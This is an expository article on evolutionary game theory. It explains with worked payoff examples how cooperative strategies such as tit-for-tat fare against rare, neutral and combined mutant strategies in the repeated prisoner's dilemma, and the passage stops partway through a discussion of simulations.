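# Robustness of Cooperation to Irrational and Mutant Play in Evolutionary Games

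## Cooperative steady states and the kinds of irrational play

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members earn payoffs that depend on what the others do, and who tend over time to adopt behaviours that earn high payoffs. Biologists created it in the early 1970s to explain why animals fight with restraint. Economists, sociologists and philosophers then adopted it because the evolution it studies can be a change in beliefs and norms as well as in genes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains.

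Much of the field concerns cooperation, which is behaviour that lowers a player's own payoff and raises someone else's. Many models have a cooperative steady state, a population composition that reproduces itself from one period to the next and in which most play is cooperative. The usual argument for such a state assumes that every player responds optimally to the others. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, doubt that assumption for large populations, where at least a few people will reason poorly, have unusual preferences or hold wrong beliefs about the rest. When they added a small share of such people to a model in which strangers meet at random, two well-known mechanisms for sustaining cooperation broke down. A cooperative steady state is robust if it survives this kind of change.

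### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. It is convenient to scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0:

| Payoff to the row player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

A player gains g > 0 by defecting on a cooperator and saves l > 0 by defecting on a defector. Defection therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, but two defectors each earn 0, while two cooperators each earn 1. Most models also assume g < 1 + l, so that mutual cooperation gives the pair a larger total than one player exploiting the other.

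Any prisoner's dilemma fits this scale. Let T be the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and S the payoff from cooperating with a defector. Then g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P). *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) uses this conversion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod's values, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, give g = 1 and l = 1/2.

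The donation game is the special case in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c. Here T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. So T − R = c, P − S = c and R − P = b − c, which means that

g = l = c/(b − c).

Defecting in the donation game saves exactly c, whoever the partner is, so g = l. This simplifies the algebra but makes the game a borderline case. Heller and Mohlin, and Clark and colleagues, found that the prospects for cooperation among strangers depend on whether g is smaller or larger than l, so a result that holds for g = l may fail when g < l or when g > l.

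If the game lasts a single round and a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn x − l(1 − x) on average and defectors earn (1 + g)x. Defectors therefore earn gx + l(1 − x) more than cooperators, which is positive for every x. If strategies with higher payoffs spread, cooperation dies out from any starting point that includes a defector.

### Repeated play and the running example

Repetition changes this, because a player can base each move on the partner's previous one. If another round follows each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, then the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ).

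Five strategies recur in the literature. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, write each as the probabilities of cooperating after the four possible outcomes of the previous round: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player defected, and both defected.

| Strategy | Rule | Four probabilities |
|---|---|---|
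| ALLC | always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| ALLD | always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| TFT, tit-for-tat | copy the partner's last move | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| GTFT, generous tit-for-tat | like TFT, but forgive a defection with probability x | (1, x, 1, x) |
| WSLS, win-stay lose-shift | repeat a move that paid well, otherwise switch | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

When the game has a definite first round, a strategy also needs an opening move. In the example that follows, every strategy except ALLD opens with cooperation.

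The running example is a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, so g = l = 1/2 and a match lasts ten rounds on average. The entries below are expected totals per match.

| Payoff to the row player | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| ALLC | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| ALLD | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Two cooperators each earn 2 a round for ten rounds. A TFT player who meets a defector loses 1 in the first round and defects from then on, so the defector earns only 3 in total. An ALLC player loses 1 in every round, and the defector earns 30.

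GTFT and WSLS lose more than TFT to a persistent defector. A GTFT player who forgives a third of defections loses 1 in the first round and an average of 1/3 in each later round. With nine later rounds expected, its expected total is −4, while ALLD's is 12. A WSLS player switches after every bad payoff, so it cooperates with ALLD in every odd-numbered round, for an expected total of about −5.3.

TFT is a best reply to itself here. Against TFT, a player who always defects (ALLD) earns b in total, while one who always cooperates earns (b − c)/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much whenever δ ≥ c/b, which is 1/3 here, far below the actual δ of 0.9. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 11, more than ALLD but much less than the 20 from cooperating.

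How a model counts rounds can determine whether selection acts against a lone TFT player among defectors. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) uses average payoffs per round in infinitely repeated matches, so the opening round carries no weight and a TFT player earns exactly as much against a defector as another defector does. In the running example, the TFT player earns 1 less, which is enough for selection to act against it.

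### Imitation and the replicator equation

In these models, players use fixed strategies in their matches and revise them on a slower timescale in light of the payoffs, usually by imitation. In Nowak (2026), *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, a player copies the strategy of a randomly chosen role model with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the role model's lead in payoff per expected game and β is the intensity of selection. A large lead makes copying nearly certain. With no lead, the player copies half the time, so even strategies with equal payoffs can become more or less common by chance.

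In a very large population that luck averages out, and several imitation rules reduce to the replicator equation or a close variant of it:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

The share x_i of strategy i grows at the rate x_i(f_i − f̄), where f_i is the strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. Researchers still use this equation more than any other in the field, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*.

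In a population with 90% TFT and 10% ALLD, TFT players earn 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1 = 17.9 and defectors earn 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The average payoff is 16.38, so the defectors' share changes at a rate of 0.1 × (2.7 − 16.38), or about −1.37 per unit of time. The unit of time is arbitrary, since multiplying every payoff by ten only makes the population change ten times faster.

Adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing either. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses the same δ and a game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is the running example with 1 added to each round's payoffs. Under Nowak's imitation rule a constant still drops out, but multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so intensities of selection are comparable between two studies only if both use the same payoff scale.

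### Steady, in equilibrium, or stable

Writers on cooperation often conflate steady states, Nash equilibria and stable states. In a steady state, the updating rule leaves the population's composition unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could earn more by switching strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. A stable state persists after a small disturbance. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) distinguish two kinds of stability. A rest point is stable if a population that starts close to it remains close, and asymptotically stable if the population also converges to it.

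In the running example, the only strategies are TFT, ALLC and ALLD, and the population evolves under the replicator equation. Four compositions of this population show that the ideas are distinct.

| Population | Steady state? | Nash equilibrium? | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ALLC | yes | no, a defector would earn 30 instead of 20 | defectors take over |
| 1/18 TFT, 17/18 ALLD | yes | yes, both earn 1/6 | moves away, towards all TFT or all ALLD |
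| All TFT | yes | yes | stays close, but need not return |
| All ALLD | yes | yes | returns |

The all-ALLC population is steady only because it contains no defector to imitate. In the mixed population everyone earns the same, but one extra TFT player shifts selection towards TFT, and one extra defector shifts it towards defection. In an all-TFT population, a few defectors earn about 3 and disappear, whereas a few ALLC players earn 20 like everybody else, so selection neither removes them nor helps them spread. Such a steady state is weakly stable, meaning that selection does not correct at least one kind of small disturbance to first order.

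For the replicator equation, Hofbauer and Sigmund list the implications that hold: every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, and every strict Nash equilibrium, in which any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, is asymptotically stable. None of the converses holds. The all-ALLC population is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium, and the mixed population is a Nash equilibrium but not stable. The third converse fails in games where the best response is to do the opposite of one's partner. In these games, a population can settle on a mix of two strategies and return to it after a small disturbance, although a player who switched from one strategy to the other would lose nothing. The best-known static test, evolutionary stability, roughly requires residents to earn strictly more than any rare newcomer.

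In models with reputations, knowing who uses which strategy may not be enough to determine the steady state. Heller and Mohlin give the example of a population in which everyone looks at three of the partner's past actions and plays the more common one. This population can stay in universal cooperation, in universal defection, or in a state where people cooperate half the time. The last state is fragile. If the cooperation rate rises to 60%, a majority of three sampled actions is cooperative with probability 0.648, so cooperation rises further in the next round.

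### What makes play irrational

In this literature, "irrational" play is play that is not a best response to what the population is doing. The term implies nothing about the player's intelligence or motives, so a person who cooperates out of principle and one who cooperates through a miscalculation count the same if they do so in the same population.

Whether a strategy is irrational therefore depends on what the other players do, and reciprocity is a best response only when enough of them reciprocate. Among TFT players, ALLD earns 3, when cooperating would earn 20. Among defectors, ALLD is the best of the three strategies, earning 0 while TFT earns −1 and ALLC −10. The threshold between TFT and ALLD is the mixed population in the table above, where one player in eighteen uses TFT. Below that share, ALLD earns more than TFT. If everyone else tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether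 to cooperate, ALLD earns 15, TFT 9.5 and ALLC 5, because a coin-tosser's next move does not depend on how anyone has treated them.

Two questions sort the cases: whether the odd player ever revises strategy, and whether the disturbance comes to an end.

| Kind of play | Does the player ever revise? | Does the disturbance end? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare mutant | yes | yes, if mutants earn less than residents |
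| Neutral mutant | yes | the arrival ends, but selection does not remove the mutants |
| Mistakes | yes, like everyone else | no, errors keep occurring |
| Continual mutation | yes, sometimes at random | no |
| Committed player | never | no, as long as the player stays |

A mutant is any player whose strategy the resident population does not use, whatever the cause. A single ALLD player among TFT players is a rare mutant, and a single ALLC player among them is a neutral one. The neutral mutant is not irrational, since ALLC is a best response to TFT, but the classification includes neutral mutants because their spread changes the payoffs of other strategies.

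A player who makes a mistake gets a single move wrong but keeps the same strategy. A TFT player who defects by accident goes back to copying the partner in the next round, while a player who has mutated to ALLD defects in every round that follows. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* distinguishes errors in which a player means to cooperate but fails to do so from errors in which an onlooker sees the wrong action. An onlooker's error can damage a player's reputation even when the player did nothing wrong.

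Under continual mutation, players drop their strategy at a steady rate and pick another at random. In Nowak's simulations, each player does this with a fixed probability at every update, so the population never consists of a single strategy for long. The player in the earlier example who tosses a coin in every round is following one rule, not mutating, and is a committed player if they never abandon it.

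Committed players do not respond to payoffs. In *Game Dynamics and Equilibrium Computation in the Population Protocol Model* (2023), agents who always cooperate or always defect never change strategy, and only the GTFT agents update. Heller and Mohlin allow a small share of committed agents to follow any of several fixed rules, at least one of which mixes cooperation and defection whatever the agent observes. A committed player may be harmless, or even be playing a best response, as an unconditional cooperator among TFT players is, but it counts as committed because it would keep its strategy even if its payoff fell.

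The table omits the player who never revises but eventually leaves. Such a player can push a population into an excursion, a temporary departure from the steady state. The questions are then how far the population moves and how long it takes to return.

### Four choices that come before any test

Whether cooperation is judged robust depends on modelling choices unrelated to the disturbance itself. The replicator equation, for example, assumes an infinite population, random meetings, no mutation, and change that is linear in payoff differences (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009, *Evolutionary game theory*).

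The robustness of cooperation depends first on which strategies a model includes, since a mutant that the model excludes cannot invade. García and Traulsen compared a model containing just ALLC, TFT and ALLD with one containing every strategy that reacts to the partner's last move. The three-strategy model overstated the level of cooperation. It left out a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects, which could become about as common as ALLD in the fuller model. An exhaustive list quickly becomes unwieldy as memory lengthens. Nowak counts 16 deterministic strategies that look back one round and 65,536 that look back two.

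Changing the updating rule can reverse the answer even when the game's payoffs stay the same. In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020) studied players who do not imitate others. Each revising player tries each action k times, against a new opponent each time, and keeps the action with the higher average payoff. One example is the one-shot game with g = l = 1/2, in a population where a small share ε cooperates.

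With k = 1, cooperation wins the comparison only if the cooperative trial is against a cooperator and the defecting trial is against a defector. This happens with probability ε(1 − ε), which is less than ε, so cooperation shrinks.

With k = 2, cooperation does better if just one of the two partners in the cooperative trials cooperates. Its average payoff is then (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4, against 0 for two defections on defectors. This happens with probability close to 2ε, so a small share ε of cooperators roughly doubles instead of dying out. The full calculation gives a steady state with about 28% cooperation, to which the population converges from any mixed starting point.

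That state is stable but is not a Nash equilibrium, since every cooperator in it would earn more by defecting. Stable rest points of the replicator equation are Nash equilibria, but this does not hold for every way of learning. As evidence that players use small samples, Arigapudi and colleagues cite 29 laboratory sessions of the one-shot game, in which the average cooperation rate was 37%. They acknowledge that players who make payoff-sensitive errors could also produce this rate. Their better evidence is that cooperation in those sessions fell as l rose and did not depend on g, as sampling predicts for small k.

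Chance matters more in smaller populations. The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, so a small share of ALLC players among TFT players stays constant, whereas in a finite population it drifts randomly. Population size can even reverse the effect of mutation. Nowak found that more mutation shortened cooperative spells in a population of 100. In populations of 500 and 1,000, it either did not change their length or increased it, up to a threshold beyond which mutation swamped selection.

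Finally, the analyst has to specify what players observe. In the running example, they see only what their current partner did to them. In Heller and Mohlin's model, they meet strangers and see a small sample of what each stranger did to others. The criterion is whether an outcome remains an equilibrium as a small share of committed players shrinks towards zero. If g is larger than l, only universal defection meets this criterion. If g is smaller, cooperation also meets it, provided that players see at least two past actions.

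Players can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma when they see only how a stranger has treated cooperators, so extra information does not always help. Defecting against a defector then does not appear on a player's record, so players can punish defectors without being mistaken for cheats.

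## Testing against one rare mutant strategy

The simplest test of a steady state is to add a small share of one mutant strategy and work out whether that share shrinks. The biologist John Maynard Smith put the test in its standard form. Write V(i, j) for the total that strategy i expects to earn in a match against strategy j. A resident strategy i is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if every other strategy j satisfies one of these conditions:

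- V(i, i) > V(j, i), so the mutant earns less against residents than they earn against each other.
- V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) > V(j, j), so the mutant ties against residents, but residents earn more against the mutant than it earns against its own kind.

Neutral stability relaxes the tie-breaker to V(i, j) ≥ V(j, j), so a resident strategy can be neutrally stable even if a mutant does exactly as well as it does.

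### From payoffs to growth rates

These conditions mention only payoffs, but the replicator equation turns them into predictions about how a mutant's share changes. Suppose a share ε of the population uses j and everyone else uses i. The population average is f̄ = (1 − ε)f_i + εf_j, so the mutants' share grows at the rate

$$f_j - \bar{f} = (1-\varepsilon)(f_j - f_i).$$

When ε is tiny, almost every match is against a resident, so f_j is close to V(j, i) and f_i is close to V(i, i). A rare mutant therefore grows at rate V(j, i) − V(i, i), its payoff against residents minus the residents' payoff against each other.

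The mutants die out exponentially if the rate is negative and spread if it is positive. In the running example, ALLD's rate among TFT players is 3 − 20 = −17, so a small share of defectors halves about every 0.04 units of time. ALLD's rate among ALLC players is 30 − 20 = +10, so the share doubles about every 0.07 units.

When the rate is zero, the outcome depends on the rare matches between mutants. With V(j, i) = V(i, i), the payoff gap f_j − f_i is ε[V(j, j) − V(i, j)], where ε is the mutants' share of the population. If the bracketed difference is negative, the mutants decline, but ever more slowly as they become rarer. If it is zero, as for ALLC among TFT players, selection does not change the mutants' share, whatever its size.

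If the bracket is positive, the mutants spread even though their initial growth rate is zero. TFT spreads this way among defectors when only the average payoff per round counts, since TFT and defection then earn the same against a defector. In the running example, two TFT players earn 2 a round against each other, while a defector averages 0 against a TFT player. TFT therefore invades, as Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1981 and *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable* (Norman, 2018) summarises.

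### The invasion barrier

A growth rate describes only a vanishingly small invasion. The invasion barrier, the share of mutants above which they earn more than the residents, measures how large an invasion the residents can repel. If a share y of the population uses ALLD and the rest use TFT, then

- TFT earns 20(1 − y) − y, and
- ALLD earns 3(1 − y).

TFT players and defectors earn equal payoffs at the mixed steady state, where the share of defectors is y = 17/18, or about 94%. TFT resists invasion by any smaller share of defectors.

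Dal Bó and Pujals (2013), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, give the general formula for one resident strategy i and one mutant strategy j. The barrier is A/(A + B), where A = V(i, i) − V(j, i) is what a player loses by playing j instead of i against residents, and B = V(j, j) − V(i, j) is what a player loses by playing i instead of j against mutants. Here A is 17 and B is 1.

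For TFT against ALLD in any donation game, the formula reduces to (bδ − c)/(δ(b − c)). With b = 3 and c = 1, the barrier is 94% at δ = 0.9, 50% at δ = 0.5 and 25% at δ = 0.4. It falls to zero at δ = 1/3, below which TFT is no longer a best reply to itself.

The same calculation for other residents, still with δ = 0.9 and with ALLD as the only mutant, gives very different barriers:

| Residents | ALLD's growth rate when rare | Invasion barrier |
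|---|---|---|
| TFT | −17 | 94% |
| GTFT, forgiving a third of defections | −8 | 67% |
| WSLS | −4.2 | 44% |
| ALLC | +10 | none |

TFT has the highest barrier in the table because a persistent defector can exploit it for only one round. But the table includes only one kind of mutant, so it doesn't show that TFT is the safest cooperative strategy, a reputation it held for a while.

### The dispute over tit-for-tat

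*Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) describes the two computer tournaments that began Axelrod and Hamilton's case for TFT. In the first, 14 strategies and one random player met in matches of 200 moves, and TFT had the highest average score. TFT won the second tournament too, against a field of 62 entrants. Axelrod and Hamilton also showed that no single mutant can do better than TFT in a TFT population if δ is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). The first threshold deters a mutant that always defects, and the second deters one that alternates between defection and cooperation. Both equal 1/3 in the running example. With Axelrod's payoffs they are 1/2 and 2/3, so δ must be at least 2/3.

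Axelrod called this property, V(i, i) ≥ V(j, i) for every j, collective stability. It makes TFT a best reply to itself but not an ESS, because ALLC scores the same as TFT against both TFT and ALLC.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, made a stronger objection. For any pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, they showed that some combination of rare mutants leaves it earning less than one of them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

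1. When residents who use a pure strategy meet each other, only one sequence of moves ever occurs. How they would react to any other sequence never shows.
2. Some mutant copies the residents along that sequence and reacts differently elsewhere. It ties with them.
3. A second mutant departs from the usual sequence, and does so in a way that makes the first mutant's reaction more profitable than the residents' reaction.

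Against TFT, the pair is tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), which cooperates for two rounds and then defects only after two defections in a row, and suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), which is TFT with an opening defection. When TFT meets STFT, each keeps punishing the other's last defection, so they take turns defecting for the rest of the match. TF2T ignores the opening defection, and from the second round on both players cooperate. In the running example this is worth a lot:

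| Payoff to the row player | against TFT | against TF2T | against STFT | average, if the shares are 98%, 1% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 20 | 20 | 8.9 | 19.89 |
| TF2T | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19.97 |
| STFT | 11.1 | 21 | 0 | 11.04 |

TF2T earns more than TFT no matter how rare mutants are, as long as some STFT players are present. TFT loses payoff by punishing STFT, while TF2T avoids that loss and still benefits from living among punishers.

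The theorem holds when δ exceeds the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which is again 1/3 here, so it covers the matches in which reciprocity is worthwhile. It also applies to defection. The same two mutants, with their roles exchanged, destabilize a population of defectors. STFT defects against ALLD and against itself, so it ties with the residents. Once a few TF2T players arrive, STFT earns 21 against them while ALLD earns 5.7.

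Farrell and Ware extended the result to finite mixtures of pure strategies in 1989, and Kim extended it to all strategies in 1994, according to Norman.

### What kind of stability tit-for-tat has

The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak argued in a series of papers, including one in 1995 on types of evolutionary stability, that the two sides were using different definitions. Kuhn (2025) compares the definitions in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*. Under all of them, a resident strategy is unstable if some mutant earns more against residents than residents do, and stable if every mutant earns less. They differ in how they treat mutants that earn the same.

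| Test | Requirement when mutant j ties against residents | What passing guarantees | Does TFT pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective stability | none | no mutant does better when vanishingly rare | yes |
| Neutral stability | V(i, j) ≥ V(j, j) | the resident survives small invasions under the replicator equation | yes |
| ESS | V(i, j) > V(j, j) | the resident eliminates any small invasion by a single strategy, under any payoff-driven rule | no, because of ALLC |
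| Boyd and Lorberbaum's test | V(i, k) ≥ V(j, k) for every strategy k | the resident survives small invasions by any mix of strategies, under any payoff-driven rule | no, because of TF2T and STFT |

A payoff-driven rule is any updating rule under which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. No strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma passes either of the last two tests if it depends only on what happens in its own match. Neutral stability, by contrast, is too permissive, since neutrally stable populations exist at every level of cooperation from none to full. It is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it does little to explain why a population would cooperate.

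So part of the disagreement was verbal. The substantive part concerns the updating rule, as the mixed population above shows. TFT scores 19.89, less than TF2T's 19.97 but more than the population average of 19.80, which the STFT players pull down. Under the replicator equation, a strategy grows if it beats the average, so TFT's share rises from 98% to nearly 99%. STFT disappears and TF2T ends at about 1.02%. Bendor and Swistak (2001) point out in *The Evolution of Norms* that if everyone instead copies whichever strategy did best, the whole population switches to TF2T in one step.

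That switch depends on a lead of 0.08 in a total of about 20, under half a percent, and real players probably would not all notice and act on it. Bendor and Swistak reply that researchers rarely know how people revise their behaviour, so a steady state is meaningful only if it survives under every rule people might use. This seems too strict a test of stability, though it is a fair test of robustness.

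TF2T's small lead can also accumulate. If something keeps STFT at 1% of the population, TF2T gains on TFT at a constant rate even under the replicator equation and becomes as common as TFT after about 57 units of time. STFT's growth rate in a population of TF2T players is 21 − 20 = +1, so the population has become open to invasion by a mutant that TFT would have repelled.

Bendor and Swistak generalised the instability result to practically every repeated two-player game. If the future matters enough, no pure strategy that depends only on its own history with a partner survives under all payoff-driven rules, but a strategy that also depends on how the partner treats others can. In their example, conformity, everyone starts as a friend. Players must cooperate with friends and defect against foes, and anyone who breaks this rule becomes a foe for good. TF2T becomes a foe as soon as it cooperates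 with STFT, so tolerating a defector is no longer an advantage. Conformity needs far more information than TFT because players have to know what happened in matches they did not play.

### How large a share a strategy needs

Almost any level of cooperation can survive in this demanding sense, so Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, also compared how common different strategies must be before they are stable. They proved that strategies which cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share of the population under a standard evolutionary dynamic. Less efficient strategies need a larger share, and pure defection is the least robust. They concluded that part of Axelrod's account was false but that his main intuition about retaliatory cooperators was right in this one sense.

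The 2001 article extends the comparison to all payoff-driven rules for strategies that, like conformity, enforce cooperation by punishing on behalf of others. With Axelrod's payoffs and very long matches, the best of these strategies need two-thirds of the population to repel an invasion. A short calculation for the worst case gives the same threshold. In that case, one mutant earns T from every other mutant, while residents earn only P from mutants. If mutants make up a share m of the population, residents average 3(1 − m) + m per round and that mutant averages (1 − m) + 5m. These are equal at m = 1/3. In general, the largest invasion such a strategy can repel is 1/(2 + g) of the population, which is 40% with the running example's payoffs.

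The same arithmetic shows why efficiency helps. If the residents cooperate with each other only in every second round, they average 2 instead of 3, and the largest invasion they can repel falls from a third to a fifth. That threshold falls to zero as the residents' payoff approaches that of mutual defection.

TFT's 94% barrier is higher than these shares, but it covers only invasion by ALLD. It approaches 100% in very long matches. The one-third figure allows for every possible combination of mutants, including unlikely ones. Which figure is more useful depends on how much the analyst knows about which mutants might appear.

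### How a single-mutant test can mislead

A strategy's stability and barrier depend on which mutants it is tested against, so a barrier is informative only alongside the list of mutants. If the only strategies are TFT and ALLD, TFT is an ESS. If ALLC is added, TFT is only neutrally stable, and if TF2T and STFT are added too, another strategy can overtake it. TF2T has a barrier of 88% against ALLD alone, second only to TFT's among the strategies here, but STFT grows in a TF2T population from even the smallest share.

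Selection does not remove a mutant whose growth rate is zero. Any pure strategy that always cooperates with its own kind also always cooperates with ALLC, so without mistakes ALLC's growth rate in such a population is zero. When a study of error-free repeated games reports that a fully cooperative population "resists all mutants", the claim can therefore only mean that no mutant has a positive growth rate. Some mutants may still be neutral, and neutral mutants can make it possible for defectors to invade. Mistakes remove many of these ties in payoff, and Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that some pure strategies are then evolutionarily stable.

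Testing mutants one at a time can miss a joint invasion, even when every mutant has a negative rate. Dal Bó and Pujals constructed populations in which the resident always cooperates with itself and drives out either of two mutants alone, whatever its initial share, but fails to repel a small invasion by both together. In a made-up example, residents earn 20 against each other and 5 against either mutant, while each mutant earns 19.9 against residents, 0 against its own kind and 20 against the other mutant. If only one mutant is present, residents earn more than it does at every share. But when each mutant makes up 2% of the population, residents earn 19.4 and each mutant earns about 19.5.

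For the replicator equation, Dal Bó and Pujals proved that examining every pair of mutants is enough to put a lower bound on the size of invasion a resident strategy repels. Larger groups of mutants need no separate check because the equation depends on payoffs from pairwise meetings. The theorem assumes that each mutant earns strictly less against residents than residents earn against each other, so it does not cover ALLC among TFT players.

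## Neutral mutants that open the way for defectors

A neutral mutant can become common by chance alone, as ALLC may among TFT players. The population may then be a mixture that was not covered by testing the original population against a rare mutant. A second test covers this case by assuming that the neutral mutants have become common and looking for another mutant that gains in the new mixture. A takeover by this route is called an indirect invasion.

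### From tit-for-tat to defection in two steps

Suppose that, in the running example, ALLC has drifted up to a share z of a TFT population. A lone ALLD player earns 3 against TFT and 30 against ALLC, so it averages 3(1 − z) + 30z = 3 + 27z. This exceeds the residents' 20 when z is above 17/27, or about 63%.

Defectors who try to displace TFT directly must make up 94% of the population before they earn more than TFT players. After the drift, even a single defector has an advantage.

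In any donation game where TFT is a best reply to itself, the threshold for ALLC is 1 − c/(bδ). Longer matches hardly raise this threshold, because they strengthen the threat of retaliation but ALLC players never retaliate. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold never exceeds 2/3, however long the match, whereas the direct barrier approaches 100% as matches lengthen.

Without selection, ALLC's share is as likely to rise as to fall, so the chance that one ALLC mutant's strategy spreads to 63% of the population before disappearing is about 1 in 63 in a population of 100 and 1 in 630 in a population of 1,000. If each player mutates at the same rate, the larger population also produces ten times as many ALLC mutants, so the two effects cancel. But the drift takes longer in a large population, and stray defectors that arrive in the meantime hurt ALLC more than TFT.

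Crossing 63% lets defectors gain but does not guarantee that they take over. Under the replicator equation, TFT's growth rate in this three-strategy population is y(18x − 1), where x is TFT's share and y is the defectors' share. TFT therefore grows whenever defectors are present and its own share is above 1/18. As the defectors exploit ALLC, ALLC shrinks, and the defectors are left facing mostly TFT players.

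| ALLC share when a few defectors arrive (the rest are TFT) | Largest share the defectors reach | Final population |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | they decline at once | about 50% ALLC, 50% TFT |
| 70% | 4% | 54% ALLC, 46% TFT |
| 90% | 79% | 1% ALLC, 99% TFT |
| 97% | 100% | all ALLD |

A few defectors therefore take over permanently only if ALLC's share of the population has passed 17/18. But when mutations are rare, an ALLC share that has reached 63% will usually reach 100% before any defector appears, and an all-ALLC population has no defence against defectors.

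### Robustness against indirect invasions

The economist Matthijs van Veelen turned this idea into a formal test in *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012). It uses two relations between a resident strategy i and a mutant j:

- j is neutral to i if V(j, i) = V(i, i) and V(j, j) = V(i, j).
- j is better than i if V(j, i) > V(i, i), or if they tie there and V(j, j) > V(i, j).

A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no mutant is better than it and no chain of mutants, each neutral to the one before, leads to a strategy that has a better mutant. TFT fails with a chain of just one neutral mutant, because ALLC is neutral to TFT and ALLD is better than ALLC.

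The test is stricter than neutral stability, since TFT is neutrally stable but can fail it. It is looser than evolutionary stability, since it allows neutral mutants that don't help another strategy invade. Suppose a model contains only TFT, ALLD and a GTFT strategy that forgives a third of defections. GTFT can drift to any share of a TFT population, but ALLD never earns more than 12 against either strategy, while the residents earn 20. TFT is therefore robust in this model, even though it is not evolutionarily stable.

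By van Veelen's theorem, a robust strategy, its neutral mutants, their neutral mutants, and so on together form a minimal evolutionarily stable set, a set that does strictly better than any outsider that ties with one of its members. Such sets are asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, so a population pushed slightly off the set returns to it, though not necessarily to the same point. In the three-strategy model, the mix of TFT and GTFT may keep changing forever while cooperation stays complete.

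In *Robustness Against Indirect Invasions in Asymmetric Games*, Narang and Shaiju extended the theorem to games whose players have different roles. In one of their examples, each player's own action adds a fixed amount to that player's payoff, and two actions tie for the largest amount. Neutrality is harmless here because players can switch between the two indefinitely without giving any third action an advantage.

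### A path out of every equilibrium

Van Veelen and the computer scientist Julián García proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that, if all strategies are allowed and the continuation probability is high enough, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is robust against indirect invasions, because every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

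As in Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem, a mutant that differs from the residents only in how it reacts to moves that never occur earns the same payoff as they do. Such a neutral mutant can drop the punishment that made defection unprofitable if the residents cooperate, or start rewarding cooperation that nobody has yet offered if they defect.

Boyd and Lorberbaum's two mutants arrive together, whereas in an indirect invasion the neutral mutant becomes common first. The second mutant then earns more than everyone else, so it spreads under any payoff-driven rule.

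Paths exist towards more cooperation as well as less, as van Veelen (2007), in *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*, had already shown. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give an example that starts from universal defection:

1. STFT, the suspicious version of TFT, drifts in among the defectors, with whom it ties.
2. A mutant appears that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies from then on. García and van Veelen call it cooperate-tit-for-tat, or CTFT.
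3. CTFT's opening cooperation wakes up the STFT players, who return it from the second round.

With the running example's payoffs, CTFT earns 17 against STFT and −1.9 against ALLD. Its share grows once STFT exceeds about 10% of the population, well below the 63% threshold on the way down. ALLD then disappears, and the population settles at about 94% CTFT and 6% STFT, which is mostly cooperative. This path also explains why the continuation probability δ must exceed c/b. CTFT loses c in the first round against STFT and earns b − c in each later one, so its expected total is positive only if δ is above that level.

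García and van Veelen then checked whether simulated populations take such paths. Their players used finite automata, machines that store a state, play the action attached to it and change state according to the partner's move. Mutations could add or delete a state, change its action or redirect a transition, so any automaton could eventually appear. The game was the running example with 1 added to every round's payoffs and shorter matches (δ = 0.75).

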